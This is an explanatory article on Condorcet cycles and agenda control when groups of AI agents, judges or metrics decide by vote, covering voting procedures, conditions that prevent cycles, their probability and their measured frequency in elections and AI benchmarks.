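# Cycling and agenda control when multiple AI agents decide collectively

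## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to vote in a circle?

Majority voting works well when a group chooses between two options, apart from ties. With three or more, most members may prefer A to B, most may prefer B to C, and most may prefer C to A. These options form a *cycle*, and no choice among them is stable, because some majority would always rather switch. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described the problem in 1785, and theorists still call it Condorcet's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that it can happen even when every member's ranking is consistent, because the inconsistency appears only when the rankings are combined.

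When majority preferences form a cycle, the group must still reach an outcome, which then depends on seemingly minor rules about which vote comes first, when a choice becomes final and what happens in a tie. Whoever sets those rules can often determine the result. Political scientists have studied this power in committees and parliaments since the middle of the twentieth century. It now matters for software as well, because developers let several AI agents (programs built on language models that act and exchange messages with little supervision) reach decisions together. Any *evaluator* can act as a voter, meaning anything that ranks options, whether or not it is an agent. Examples include an AI judge, a performance metric and a reward model (a model trained to score outputs). Three evaluators are enough for a cycle.

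### Three metrics and three models

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a cycle in the testing of language models. MMLU tests models in 57 subjects, and the HELM testing framework records how often each model answers correctly, how long it takes and how long its answers are. *Beyond Arrow* treats each of these metrics as a voter. The results for three models on formal logic were as follows.

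| | Accuracy (share correct) | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) |
| Middle | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (1.17) |
| Worst | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

These are old models, from 2023 and early 2024, and they serve only as an illustration. When they are compared two at a time, each winner is better on two of the three metrics. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, and Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. But GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is faster and briefer, so the three results form a circle.

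The *majority relation* records which option beats which in these two-way votes. An option that beats every other is a *Condorcet winner*. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) gives the usual argument for choosing a Condorcet winner where one exists, which is that a coordinated majority could overturn any other choice. The formal logic example has no Condorcet winner, so a coordinated majority could overturn every choice. If a fourth model joined and lost to all three, those three would still beat each other in a circle. They would form the *top cycle*, the smallest set of options whose members each beat everything outside it.

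This seems paradoxical partly because we tend to speak of "the majority" as if it were one group. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that with more than two options there are likely to be several majorities, made up of different voters. Here, the accuracy and length agents form the majority in one vote, the accuracy and time agents in another, and the time and length agents in the third.

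Disagreement alone is not enough to produce a cycle. When three metrics each rank a different model first, whether there is a cycle depends on how they rank the other two. On another MMLU subject, human aging, Gordienko and colleagues compare two versions of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. Each metric again ranks a different model first, but the older GPT-4 ranks above each of the other models on two of the three metrics, so there is no cycle.

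Adding up ranks instead of counting two-way votes doesn't help either. In the formal logic table, each model comes first once, second once and third once, so the totals are equal. Averaging the raw scores would first require deciding how many correct answers a second of waiting is worth, and whoever decides that more or less chooses the model.

### Three agendas, three winners

Suppose a team must adopt one of the three models and chooses by vote, counting each metric as one voter. A person, agent or program, called the *agenda setter*, has to draw up the *agenda*, which is the list of options and the order in which the group votes on them. A common way to vote is the *amendment procedure*. The group votes between two options, then between the winner and the next option, and so on through the list, and it adopts the winner of the last vote. According to *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck,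 Chen and colleagues, 2015), the US Congress and the parliaments of Britain, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland use this procedure.

Suppose also that voting is *sincere*, meaning that in each vote, every voter backs the option it ranks higher, without looking ahead to later votes. With three options, there are only three substantively different agendas, one for each option the setter can hold back until the last vote.

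| First vote | Survivor | Held back to the last vote | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 against Qwen1.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Qwen1.5 against GPT-3.5 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Qwen1.5 | Qwen1.5 |

The option held back from the first vote always wins. In a cycle of three, only one option can beat it, and that option loses the first vote. For instance, only Qwen1.5 can beat GPT-3.5, so a setter who favours GPT-3.5 puts Qwen1.5 against GPT-4 first, and GPT-4 eliminates it. The setter can get any of the three models adopted this way without changing any ballots, and the result looks legitimate because the adopted model won its final vote by two to one.

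None of this works on the human aging rankings, because they have a Condorcet winner. Under the amendment procedure with sincere voting, a Condorcet winner survives every vote it enters, so it wins on any agenda, as Bredereck and colleagues note.

The advantage of going last is specific to this procedure. Many continental European parliaments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, use the *successive procedure*, which puts options to a vote one at a time and adopts the first to win a majority. Bredereck and colleagues define a sincere voter as one that accepts an option only if it prefers that option to all those still to come. On the formal logic rankings, the opening option always fails because only one metric ranks it top, and the majority then chooses between the remaining two. A setter who wants Qwen1.5 to win should therefore open with GPT-4, the only model that could beat it.

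When a metric is used as a voter, it always counts in favor of the option that scores better on it. An AI agent that can read the agenda may instead vote *strategically*, aiming to influence the final result even if that means rejecting the option it prefers in the current round. A single strategic voter can be enough to upset the agenda setter's plan.

### Defaults, commit rules and tie-breaks

The outcome can also depend on the *default*, or status quo, which is what happens if the group adopts nothing. Parliaments that use the amendment procedure normally vote between the proposals first, then put the winner against the status quo. *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern* (Bochsler, 2009) explains that in a cycle, the status quo wins because it enters last, unless voters are strategic. If the team in the example already ran GPT-3.5, it would keep that model, although Qwen1.5 is both faster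 and more accurate.

Bochsler's own case shows the same thing among people. On 28 November 2004, voters in the Swiss canton of Bern answered three questions about how state employees should get pay rises. The cantonal parliament's reform beat the existing law with 51.6% of the vote. The existing law beat a rival reform, the "people's amendment", with 50.6%. But the people's amendment beat the parliament's reform with 51.1%. Bern's rules enacted the parliament's reform because it alone had beaten the existing law. The amendment procedure would have kept the existing law, because the people's amendment would have beaten the parliament's reform in the first vote and lost to the existing law in the second. Bochsler suspects that strategic voting produced the cycle, so the case is better evidence of how much the rules mattered than of what voters really preferred.

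A *commit rule* says when a provisional choice becomes final. Suppose the team starts with GPT-4 and anyone can challenge the current choice at any time. GPT-3.5 displaces GPT-4, Qwen1.5 displaces GPT-3.5, GPT-4 displaces Qwen1.5, and the process never ends by itself. A limit on the number of challenges, even one meant only to save time, determines which model the team chooses. A limit of one yields GPT-3.5, two yields Qwen1.5, and three brings back GPT-4.

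A *tie-break* selects an outcome when the votes alone do not. Miller describes two common ones. Some groups keep the status quo when there is a tie, which favours that option over the others. Other groups give the chair a casting vote, which gives the chair more influence than the other voters.

All three kinds of rule appear together in MALLM, a framework for discussions among language-model agents that Kaesberg (2024) built and tested in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*. In its voting mode, the agents normally discuss a question for three rounds, write their final answers and vote. If the vote is tied, they discuss for another round and vote again. If they reach the maximum number of rounds without a decision, the system uses the first agent's answer. Such deadlocks can be common. When Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*,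 let agents approve as many answers as they liked, the groups failed to agree in 59% of cases, because the agents often approved everything. With a fallback like MALLM's, the first agent's answer would be used in those cases.

### Where AI agents decide together

Developers already combine the judgements of several AI systems. Panels of language models grade the output of other models by majority, as in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Agents debate and then vote, as in MALLM. In simulations, agents also vote on how to manage shared resources. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents share a fishery, write laws for it as short computer programs and enact them by majority vote. The agents in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) elect leaders to help manage a shared resource.

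Often an *orchestrator*, an agent or program that assigns the others' work and assembles the result, takes the place of a vote. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists summaries, votes, consensus and structured merging as ways for an orchestrator to combine what its sub-agents return. The orchestrator in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) chooses when to stop the work and then merges the workers' reports, so it controls both the commit rule and the final wording. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026) the orchestrator also writes the final answer, but if a deadline passes first, the system substitutes a default in the sense above, an automatic digest of the agents' shared message board.

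Cycles in such systems are easy to miss. The fishery agents vote yes or no on each law, so their ballots don't directly record whether a majority prefers one rival law to another. Bochsler makes the same criticism of most human voting procedures. Leaderboards also hide cycles. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, observe that the standard methods for ranking AI agents from people's comparisons give each agent a score. Scores always put the agents in order, even when the preferences behind them form a cycle.

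### Disagreeing about what to want and about what is true

How much a cycle matters depends on what the voters disagree about. Condorcet's 1785 essay also contains the jury theorem, which concerns questions with a right answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty. If each voter has the same chance, better than one half, of being right, and the voters err independently, then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Three such voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 78% of the time, and nine do so about 90% of the time.

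A yes-or-no question has only two options, so voting on it can't produce a cycle. The danger is in assuming that the agents' votes are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones and did not meaningfully outperform its best single member.

If agents rank three or more candidate answers to a factual question, their majorities can still form a circle. But then at least one of those majorities is wrong, and further evidence can show which. For three options, Condorcet proposed keeping the two majority verdicts that are most probable and dropping the third. This is sensible when votes are noisy evidence of the truth, but it doesn't help with the formal logic example, because all three majorities there are two to one.

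More evidence would not help there either, because accuracy, speed and brevity are different things to want from a model, and each metric measures its own correctly. The same goes for agents that must divide a catch of fish, or that answer to users with different priorities. Cycles matter most in cases like these, because no fact outside the vote shows that the agenda setter's result was wrong. We can learn little about these cases from experiments on accuracy. Kaesberg and colleagues, for example, compared seven decision rules on six sets of questions with known answers, which shows how often a group of agents is right but not what it does when there is no right answer.

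For such groups there are two things to find out: when their rankings form a cycle, and who gains when they do.

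## When will a group's preferences form a cycle?

A group whose members disagree about which option is best can still avoid cycles if they all see the options as lying along one line. Suppose five agents share a computing account and must choose a monthly spending limit of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000. One agent favours $10,000, two favour $20,000, one favours $40,000 and one favours $50,000. Each agent likes a limit less the further it is above or below the agent's favourite. These preferences are called *single-peaked* because a graph of how much an agent likes each limit would rise to a single peak and then fall.

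The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median voter's favourite is then a Condorcet winner. The proof is short when the number of voters is odd. The median voter is the middle one when voters are ordered by their favourite limits, from lowest to highest. Let M be that voter's favourite, which here is $20,000. The median voter prefers M to any higher limit. So does every voter earlier in the order, because M either is that voter's favourite or lies between that favourite and the higher limit. Together these voters are more than half of the group, so M beats every higher limit. The same argument in reverse shows that M beats every lower limit.

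The options therefore cannot form a cycle. Preferences remain single-peaked when options are removed, so every possible shortlist has a Condorcet winner, and a shortlist made up of a cycle would have none. With an even number of voters, options between the two middle favourites can tie, so the tie-break matters, but cycles are still impossible.

The two MMLU examples differ in this respect. On human aging, no metric ranks the older GPT-4 last, so the three models fit on a line with the older GPT-4 in the middle. On formal logic, each model comes last on one metric, so whichever model goes in the middle, one metric's ranking places both ends above it and has two peaks.

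In 1966 Amartya Sen found a broader condition, *value restriction*. Within every set of three options, there must be one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks last, or one that no voter ranks in the middle. Single-peaked preferences always meet this condition, because the option between the other two on the line is nobody's last choice of the three. A set of three also meets it if it includes a divisive proposal that everyone ranks either first or last.

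To see why value restriction prevents cycles, suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so some voter prefers A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks them A, B, C. By the same reasoning, some voter ranks them B, C, A and another ranks them C, A, B. Across these three rankings, each option comes first, second and last once, which value restriction rules out.

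Longer cycles need no separate check. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that any cycle contains a cycle of three if no two options tie. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and the cycle continues through other options back to A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A beats C, removing B leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

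An orchestrator that has every agent's full ranking could therefore test for value restriction before a vote. A group can fail the test without having a cycle, because the test doesn't depend on how many agents hold each ranking. If three of five agents have identical rankings, their top option wins whatever the other two think.

### Why a second dimension brings cycles back

Agents often disagree about several things at once. Suppose three agents, responsible for speed, cost and safety respectively, must choose a plan for releasing software. Each has an ideal plan and prefers plans that are closer to it. The three ideals are the corners of a triangle with sides three units long. Plan X lies on the side between speed and cost, one unit from the speed corner. Plan Y lies between cost and safety, one unit from the cost corner. Plan Z lies between safety and speed, one unit from the safety corner.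 The distances from each agent's ideal to each plan are as follows:

| | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed agent | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Cost agent | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Safety agent | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The cost and safety agents prefer Y to X, the speed and safety agents prefer Z to Y, and the speed and cost agents prefer X to Z. Each plan is a reasonable compromise between two agents but loses to another plan.

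Looking for a better compromise doesn't help, because every point loses to some other point. No point lies on all three lines through the triangle's sides, so any plan is off at least one of them. Moving the plan straight towards that line, at a right angle to it, brings the plan closer to both agents at the ends of that side, and they are a majority.

Charles Plott showed in 1967 how special an arrangement must be to avoid this. If the number of voters is odd and exactly one has its ideal at a given point, that point is unbeaten only if the other voters form pairs whose members want to move in exactly opposite directions. Any move away from the point then pleases at most one member of each pair and displeases the voter at the centre, so it can't win a majority. Three agents meet this condition only if their ideals lie on a straight line. Five agents can meet it with one in the centre and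 two opposed pairs around it, but a slight shift in one agent's ideal is enough to break the condition. When no point is unbeaten, cycles usually run through almost the whole space, according to the McKelvey–Schofield theorem.

Plott's condition applies to a group that could adopt any point in the space. A group with a fixed shortlist may well have a Condorcet winner, because the plan that would defeat it is not on the list. But language-model agents can easily write new proposals, as the fishery agents do when they draft laws, and a group that lets them do so is closer to Plott's setting. Even then, if more than half of the agents share one ideal, as copies of a single model with the same instructions might, that ideal beats everything else.

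### Requiring more than a majority

A group can also require more than a bare majority for one option to defeat another. Kenjiro Nakamura proved in 1979 that each such voting rule has a number, now called its *Nakamura number*, and that cycles are impossible when there are fewer options than this number. If there are n agents and an option needs q votes to defeat another, where q is less than n, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up.

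An agent with a consistent ranking cannot be on the winning side at every step of a cycle, because it would then prefer A to B, B to C and so on back to A. So every agent must be missing from at least one winning side. Each winning side is missing at most n − q agents, so a cycle needs at least n/(n − q) steps to leave every agent out at least once.

With five agents and a quota of four, each winning side can lack at most one agent, so a cycle needs at least five steps and therefore at least five options. Five options form a cycle if the agents rank them A-B-C-D-E, B-C-D-E-A, C-D-E-A-B, D-E-A-B-C and E-A-B-C-D. Four of the five agents then prefer A to B, four prefer B to C, four prefer C to D, four prefer D to E, and four prefer E to A.

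| Agents | Votes needed to win | Nakamura number | Most options with no possible cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 | 67 | 4 | 3 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 9 |

A two-thirds rule gives only limited protection against cycles. With nine agents, it guarantees no more than a simple majority does, and with a hundred, it guarantees that there will be no cycle only if there are at most three options.

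Higher quotas prevent cycles by leaving more pairs of options undecided. Suppose two of five agents rank three options A-B-C, two rank them B-C-A, and one ranks them C-A-B. Under simple majority, A beats B three votes to two, B beats C four to one, and C beats A three to two. With a quota of four votes, only B's win over C counts. A and B are both unbeaten, so either one stays in place if it is the default.

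Nakamura's count doesn't help when agents can propose any point in a space, because there are then infinitely many options. Joseph Greenberg found in 1979 how high the quota must be in that case. In d dimensions, some option is unbeaten whenever q is more than d/(d + 1) of n. That means more than half in one dimension, which agrees with Black's result, more than two thirds in two, and more than three quarters in three. Five agents choosing along three dimensions would need four votes, and adding a fourth dimension would require unanimity. Greenberg assumed that the set of options is bounded, includes its edges and contains every blend of any two options in it. He also assumed that preferences change continuously across the space, and that an agent who prefers two options to a third also prefers any blend of the two to the third. The result guarantees an unbeaten option, but there may still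 be cycles among the others.

Greenberg's quota approaches unanimity as the number of dimensions grows because it has to work for even the worst arrangement of voters. In 1988 Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed that a 64% majority is enough in any number of dimensions if the voters are not too polarised. They assumed a very large electorate in which everyone prefers options closer to their ideal and the ideals form one broad hump, without separate clusters (technically, their density is concave over a convex region). No option can then beat the average of all the ideals. A challenger attracts only the voters on its own side of a flat boundary halfway between the two points. The side that contains the average holds at least 1/e of the voters, or about 37%, so the challenger gets at most about 63%.

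Teams of AI agents may easily break the assumption about clusters. Suppose 300 agents are built from three models, and each corner of the triangle is the ideal of 100 agents. The average of their ideals is the centre of the triangle, which loses to some point on each side by 200 votes to 100, a 67% majority. Adding agents doesn't help if they still fall into three camps.

### What random rankings predict

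These conditions rule out cycles, but they don't determine how likely cycles are when the conditions aren't met. Theorists usually start from the *impartial culture* model, in which each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, so the chance of having no Condorcet winner is 5.6%. As the number of voters grows, this chance approaches 8.8%, a limit that Guilbaud derived in 1952.

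The risk rises with the number of options. For large electorates it is about 18% with four options, 25% with five and 49% with ten. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* (Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, 2005) proves that each added option makes a Condorcet winner less likely, with the probability approaching zero as options are added.

Small panels with many options are the more relevant case for AI, because a few judges may have to compare hundreds of candidate answers. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) calculates how fast the chance of a Condorcet winner falls as options are added, for any fixed odd number of voters. With three voters and m options, the chance is roughly 2.78/√m, or about 28% for 100 options and 9% for 1,000. With five voters it falls faster, in proportion to m^(−2/3).

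But impartial culture is a poor guide to agents built on similar base models (the general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular tasks), because it assumes that voters have nothing in common and that no option is better than any other. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, also study the Mallows model, in which everyone's ranking scatters around one shared ranking. A ranking's probability falls by a constant factor for each swap of neighbouring options needed to turn the shared ranking into it. If voters lean towards the shared ranking even slightly, the probability that its top option is the Condorcet winner approaches 1 as voters are added to a fixed list of options. This happens because each voter is more likely than not to prefer that option to any given rival.

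Even a moderate pull lowers the risk of a cycle in a small group. If each swap halves a ranking's probability, three voters and three options produce a cycle about 3% of the time instead of 5.6%. As voters are added, the risk falls towards zero, whereas under impartial culture it rises.

The overlap in the nine AI judges' errors suggests that AI evaluators often resemble one another in roughly this way. If so, their preferences should form fewer cycles than random rankings would. But errors on questions with known answers are only indirect evidence of how agents rank options when there is no right answer. Fewer cycles also wouldn't necessarily make their decisions better, because the top option in their shared ranking may be a bad one.

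Developers can also make cycles more likely than they would be with random rankings by giving agents conflicting roles. Suppose every agent holds one of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with equal probability. Three agents then form a cycle whenever they hold three different rankings, which happens 22% of the time. Sauermann proved that rotated rankings like these give the lowest possible chance of a Condorcet winner, for any number of options and any odd number of voters. Some theorists had thought impartial culture was the worst case. If there are at least three options, adding voters makes a winner still less likely, until a cycle is almost certain. So the chance of a cycle in a large team can be close to zero or close to one, depending on whether its members share a ranking or are split evenly among rotated ones.

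### A single score cannot represent a cycle

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences by fitting a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then training the language model to produce responses with high scores. Liu and colleagues study when a score can represent the majority's preferences, meaning only that if more than half of the people prefer one response to another, the preferred one gets the higher score. Assuming no ties, they prove that such a score exists if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle.

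Scores always put responses in order, so they can't fit a cycle. Conversely, a majority relation with no ties and no cycles is a complete ranking, and one can score each response by its place in it. This proof applies to any reward model design, so neither a larger model nor more data would allow scores to fit a cycle.

For three responses, Liu and colleagues simulated random divisions of a population among the six possible rankings and found that about 6% of the divisions were cyclic. This figure differs from the 5.6% for impartial culture because the shares of the six rankings are themselves random here. They also prove that with three or more people and equally likely rankings, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as responses are added. The same holds when some responses tend to be more popular than others, as long as there is a fixed limit on how much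 more popular they are.

Even if there is a cycle somewhere among a thousand responses, it may involve only mediocre ones. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses beat one another in a circle while a fourth beats all three, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. No score can represent all of those preferences, but a score can still rank the fourth response first.

More worryingly, Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner also falls to zero as the number of responses grows, even when some responses are more popular than others. This is compatible with the Mallows result, in which a winner becomes nearly certain as voters are added to a fixed list of options, because Liu and colleagues keep the voters fixed and add responses. They also limit how far ahead any response can be, so the leader faces more and more rivals that are nearly as good. Which result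 better describes a team of agents therefore depends on what the team is choosing from. A few judges comparing a thousand similar drafts are closer to Liu and colleagues' case, while a large panel with a shortlist of clearly unequal options is closer to the Mallows model.

### Agents that keep adjusting to one another

So far the group has counted votes from agents with fixed preferences. Agents may instead watch what the others do and keep revising their answers, without voting. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, analyses a mathematical model of this process. Each agent's underlying preferences stay the same, but in every round it updates its probability of giving each possible response. It shifts towards responses that would do well in comparisons against some standard, and incurs a penalty for straying from a reference point.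 Raising a setting called the temperature makes the penalty heavier and the agent more cautious. The standard and the reference point can each be fixed or come from the other agents that the agent observes.

When the standard is fixed and the reference point comes from the other agents, each response effectively has a score, so cycles can't arise. If one response has the highest weighted total score, all the agents converge on it. An agent's weight is its share of the network's long-run attention divided by its temperature. Vojnović tested this case with three copies of a small language model, each trained towards a different quality that human raters had scored. After 25 rounds, the copies collectively favoured the predicted response on 94% of the relevant prompts in one set-up and 93% in another. But each prompt had only two responses, so the experiment could not have produced a cycle.

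Cycles become possible when both the standard and the reference point come from the other agents. The outcome then depends on how the responses compare in pairs, averaged over the agents with the same weights. If one response beats every other in this weighted comparison, agents that start close enough to it converge on it. If no response does, and there are no ties, no single response attracts the group, and even when all the agents nearly agree on one, they drift away from it.

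A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each agent's own preferences are consistent. Vojnović gives an example with three equally weighted agents that score three responses 2-1-0, 0-2-1 and 1-0-2. In the weighted comparison, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with a probability of about 53%.

Vojnović shows two ways a group may behave when no response attracts it. In one simulation, two agents settle on a mixture, giving each of three responses with equal probability. In another, three agents never settle. Even in the last 2,000 of 200,000 rounds, the group's collective probability for each response swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, although its average over time is steady. The agents in both simulations individually have circular preferences, so neither run shows what agents with consistent preferences would do.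 How groups behave in general when no response wins the weighted comparison is still an open problem.

The process always settles, even if preferences are cyclic, when each agent is anchored to its own fixed starting point and every temperature is above 0.5. The agents usually end up with different answers, however. At lower temperatures, the process may not settle. Vojnović proves that a single anchored agent with fully cyclic preferences keeps moving if its temperature is below about 0.29, unless it starts exactly at the balance point, but leaves open what happens between 0.29 and 0.5.

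When a group never settles, the response it favours depends on the round in which someone stops the process, so the stopping time acts as a commit rule.

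## How often are cycles found among voters and among AI evaluators?

National elections almost never produce a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, looked for cycles in surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries, averaging about 1,730 respondents each. They turned each respondent's ratings of up to nine parties or candidates, given on an 11-point scale, into a ranking and compared the options two at a time. A cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Cycles among less popular options were also rare. Five of the 8,099 possible sets of three options (0.06%) formed a cycle, compared with nearly 9% for large electorates with random rankings.

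Surveys record what people say they like. Ranked ballots record how they voted, and Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four large collections of them:

| Ballots | Contests | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

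The two American exceptions were both very close. In a 2021 election for the Minneapolis city council, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked them the opposite way, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. Minneapolis voters couldn't rank all five candidates, and *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) notes that the cycle might have disappeared if they could. In the other exception, a 2022 school board election in Oakland, the narrowest margin was 46 votes. This is the first documented cycle in which voters could rank every candidate.

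A Condorcet winner doesn't always win the election. In Alaska's special election for Congress in 2022, Nick Begich would have beaten each rival head to head, but the count eliminated him first because he had the fewest first preferences. But American ranked-choice elections almost always choose the Condorcet winner, according to *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023).

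### Why large electorates rarely cycle

Cycles can be rare even when voters don't agree on a single left-right line. In a large electorate, nearly every possible ranking appears on somebody's ballot, so the strict conditions that rule out cycles almost never hold. Barbaro and Kurella found that it took two or three dimensions to describe people's ratings in most elections, which would make cycles likely if voters could pick any point in that space. But voters choose from a short list of parties, and cycles are rare as long as few voters rank the party in the middle last.

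The Dutch election of 2017 shows how this works even when the margins are tiny. The centre-left party D66 lay between GroenLinks on its left and the conservative VVD on its right. Among 938 respondents, D66 beat the VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks. If both of the first two results had gone the other way, the three parties would have formed a cycle. A slightly different sample could not easily have done this, because only people who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last help to reverse both results, and they made up 5% of the sample. Most other people who help to reverse one result help to preserve the other. Barbaro and Kurella redrew each election's sample 10,000 times, and in 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the redrawn samples contained a cycle that removed the Condorcet winner.

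Cycles also become rarer as the number of voters grows, because chance matters less. In simulations that place voters and three candidates in a space of political issues, a cycle appears about 5% of the time with 100 voters, 0.5% with 1,000 and 0.06% with 10,000.

Both advantages are weaker in small groups. The online polls in Todd and Volić's collection come from a free service that anyone can use to rank anything, and those with a Condorcet winner had an average of nine options and 33 ballots. More than a quarter of the polls had no Condorcet winner, in some cases because of ties, which are common when few people vote. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, counted actual cycles in an earlier set of 10,354 polls and found them in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Size may not explain the whole decline, because large and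 small polls may also differ in subject. But even the small polls had fewer cycles than random rankings would produce. If 25 people ranked seven options at random, there would be no Condorcet winner about 36% of the time.

Older evidence suggests a similar rate. By 2014, researchers had examined 265 real elections of all sizes in 37 studies and found 25 cycles, or 9.4%. The true rate is probably lower, since finding a cycle is more interesting to publish than finding none.

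How often cycles occur can depend as much on what is being ranked as on the number of voters. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers rankings from many sources, including Formula 1, the Tour de France and comparisons of cities. In 86% of its cases there is a Condorcet winner, and in another 8% some option ties at least once but never loses. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to some other option. These cases must contain a cycle, because moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it eventually leads back to an earlier option. Among the city rankings, 35% of cases are of this last kind.

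A committee of five AI agents is more like the small polls than a national election. Its agents may write their own options, while parties and nomination rules narrow the choice for voters. The low rates of cycling in national elections are therefore weak evidence that such a committee is safe from cycles.

### Metrics as voters

The most detailed counts for AI evaluators come from Gordienko and colleagues, who found the cycle on formal logic among accuracy, speed and brevity. They compared 23 language models on 57 MMLU subjects and found at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects. For each subject, they took every set of three metrics from a list of six: accuracy, running time, length in bytes, number of output tokens, and two measures based on the probabilities that a model assigns to text. They counted a cycle when majorities of the three metrics ranked any three models in a circle.

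Cycles exist in 89% of subjects, but we can infer little from this about how often a decision based on these metrics would run into one. A subject counts as cyclic if it has even one cycle. Six metrics make 20 sets of three, and the 22 models with results on every subject make 1,540 sets of three, so each subject had up to 30,800 chances to count. Three random rankings of only nine models produce a cycle somewhere 86% of the time. A subject's only cycle may also involve three mediocre models that nobody would choose.

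A second test by Gordienko and colleagues is better suited to that question. They fixed 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of three to six metrics, and checked every combination on every subject, for a total of 198,702 cases. The majority relation formed a consistent ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The difference grows with the number of models. With three metrics, cycles appeared in 1.7% of cases for three models, compared with 5.6% for random rankings, and in 20% of cases for nine models, compared with 86% for random rankings.

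But this test probably makes cycles look too rare. Four of its six metrics measure accuracy and differ only in how strictly the model's answer must match the wording of the correct one. The other two, running time and length, measure efficiency. The results for sets of three metrics show how much the mixture matters:

| Metrics that vote | Rankings single-peaked | No cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100.00% |
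| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

When two accuracy metrics rank the models almost identically, they form a majority on nearly every pair, and the third metric hardly matters. Cycles become common only when all three metrics measure different things, appearing in about 19% of those cases. Whoever picks the metrics can therefore largely decide whether cycles occur. Adding a second accuracy metric makes cycles rarer only because it gives accuracy two of the three votes.

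The broader count of single-peaked rankings shows the same pattern. Rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, or 41%. The share was 99% for combinations with only accuracy metrics and 33% for those that included an efficiency metric. Many combinations whose rankings were not single-peaked on every subject had no cycles either.

A cycle among lower-ranked options is of little use to an agenda setter if there is a Condorcet winner. Gordienko and colleagues checked how often a Condorcet winner existed on three benchmarks, using three metrics for each. The PMLB and OpenML benchmarks compare conventional machine-learning classifiers, six in one and seven in the other.

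| Benchmark | Metrics | Cases | No cycle anywhere | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Accuracy, running time, length | 4,731 | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | Accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 63 | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | Accuracy, training time, test time | 80 | 50% | 76% |

On OpenML, 24% of datasets had no Condorcet winner, the same rate as for three random rankings of seven options. On PMLB the rate was 5%, compared with 20% for random rankings of six options. Robustness metrics measure something close to accuracy, while fast classifiers are often not accurate. So AI evaluators resemble one another and rarely cycle when they measure similar things, but they can cycle as often as random rankings when they don't.

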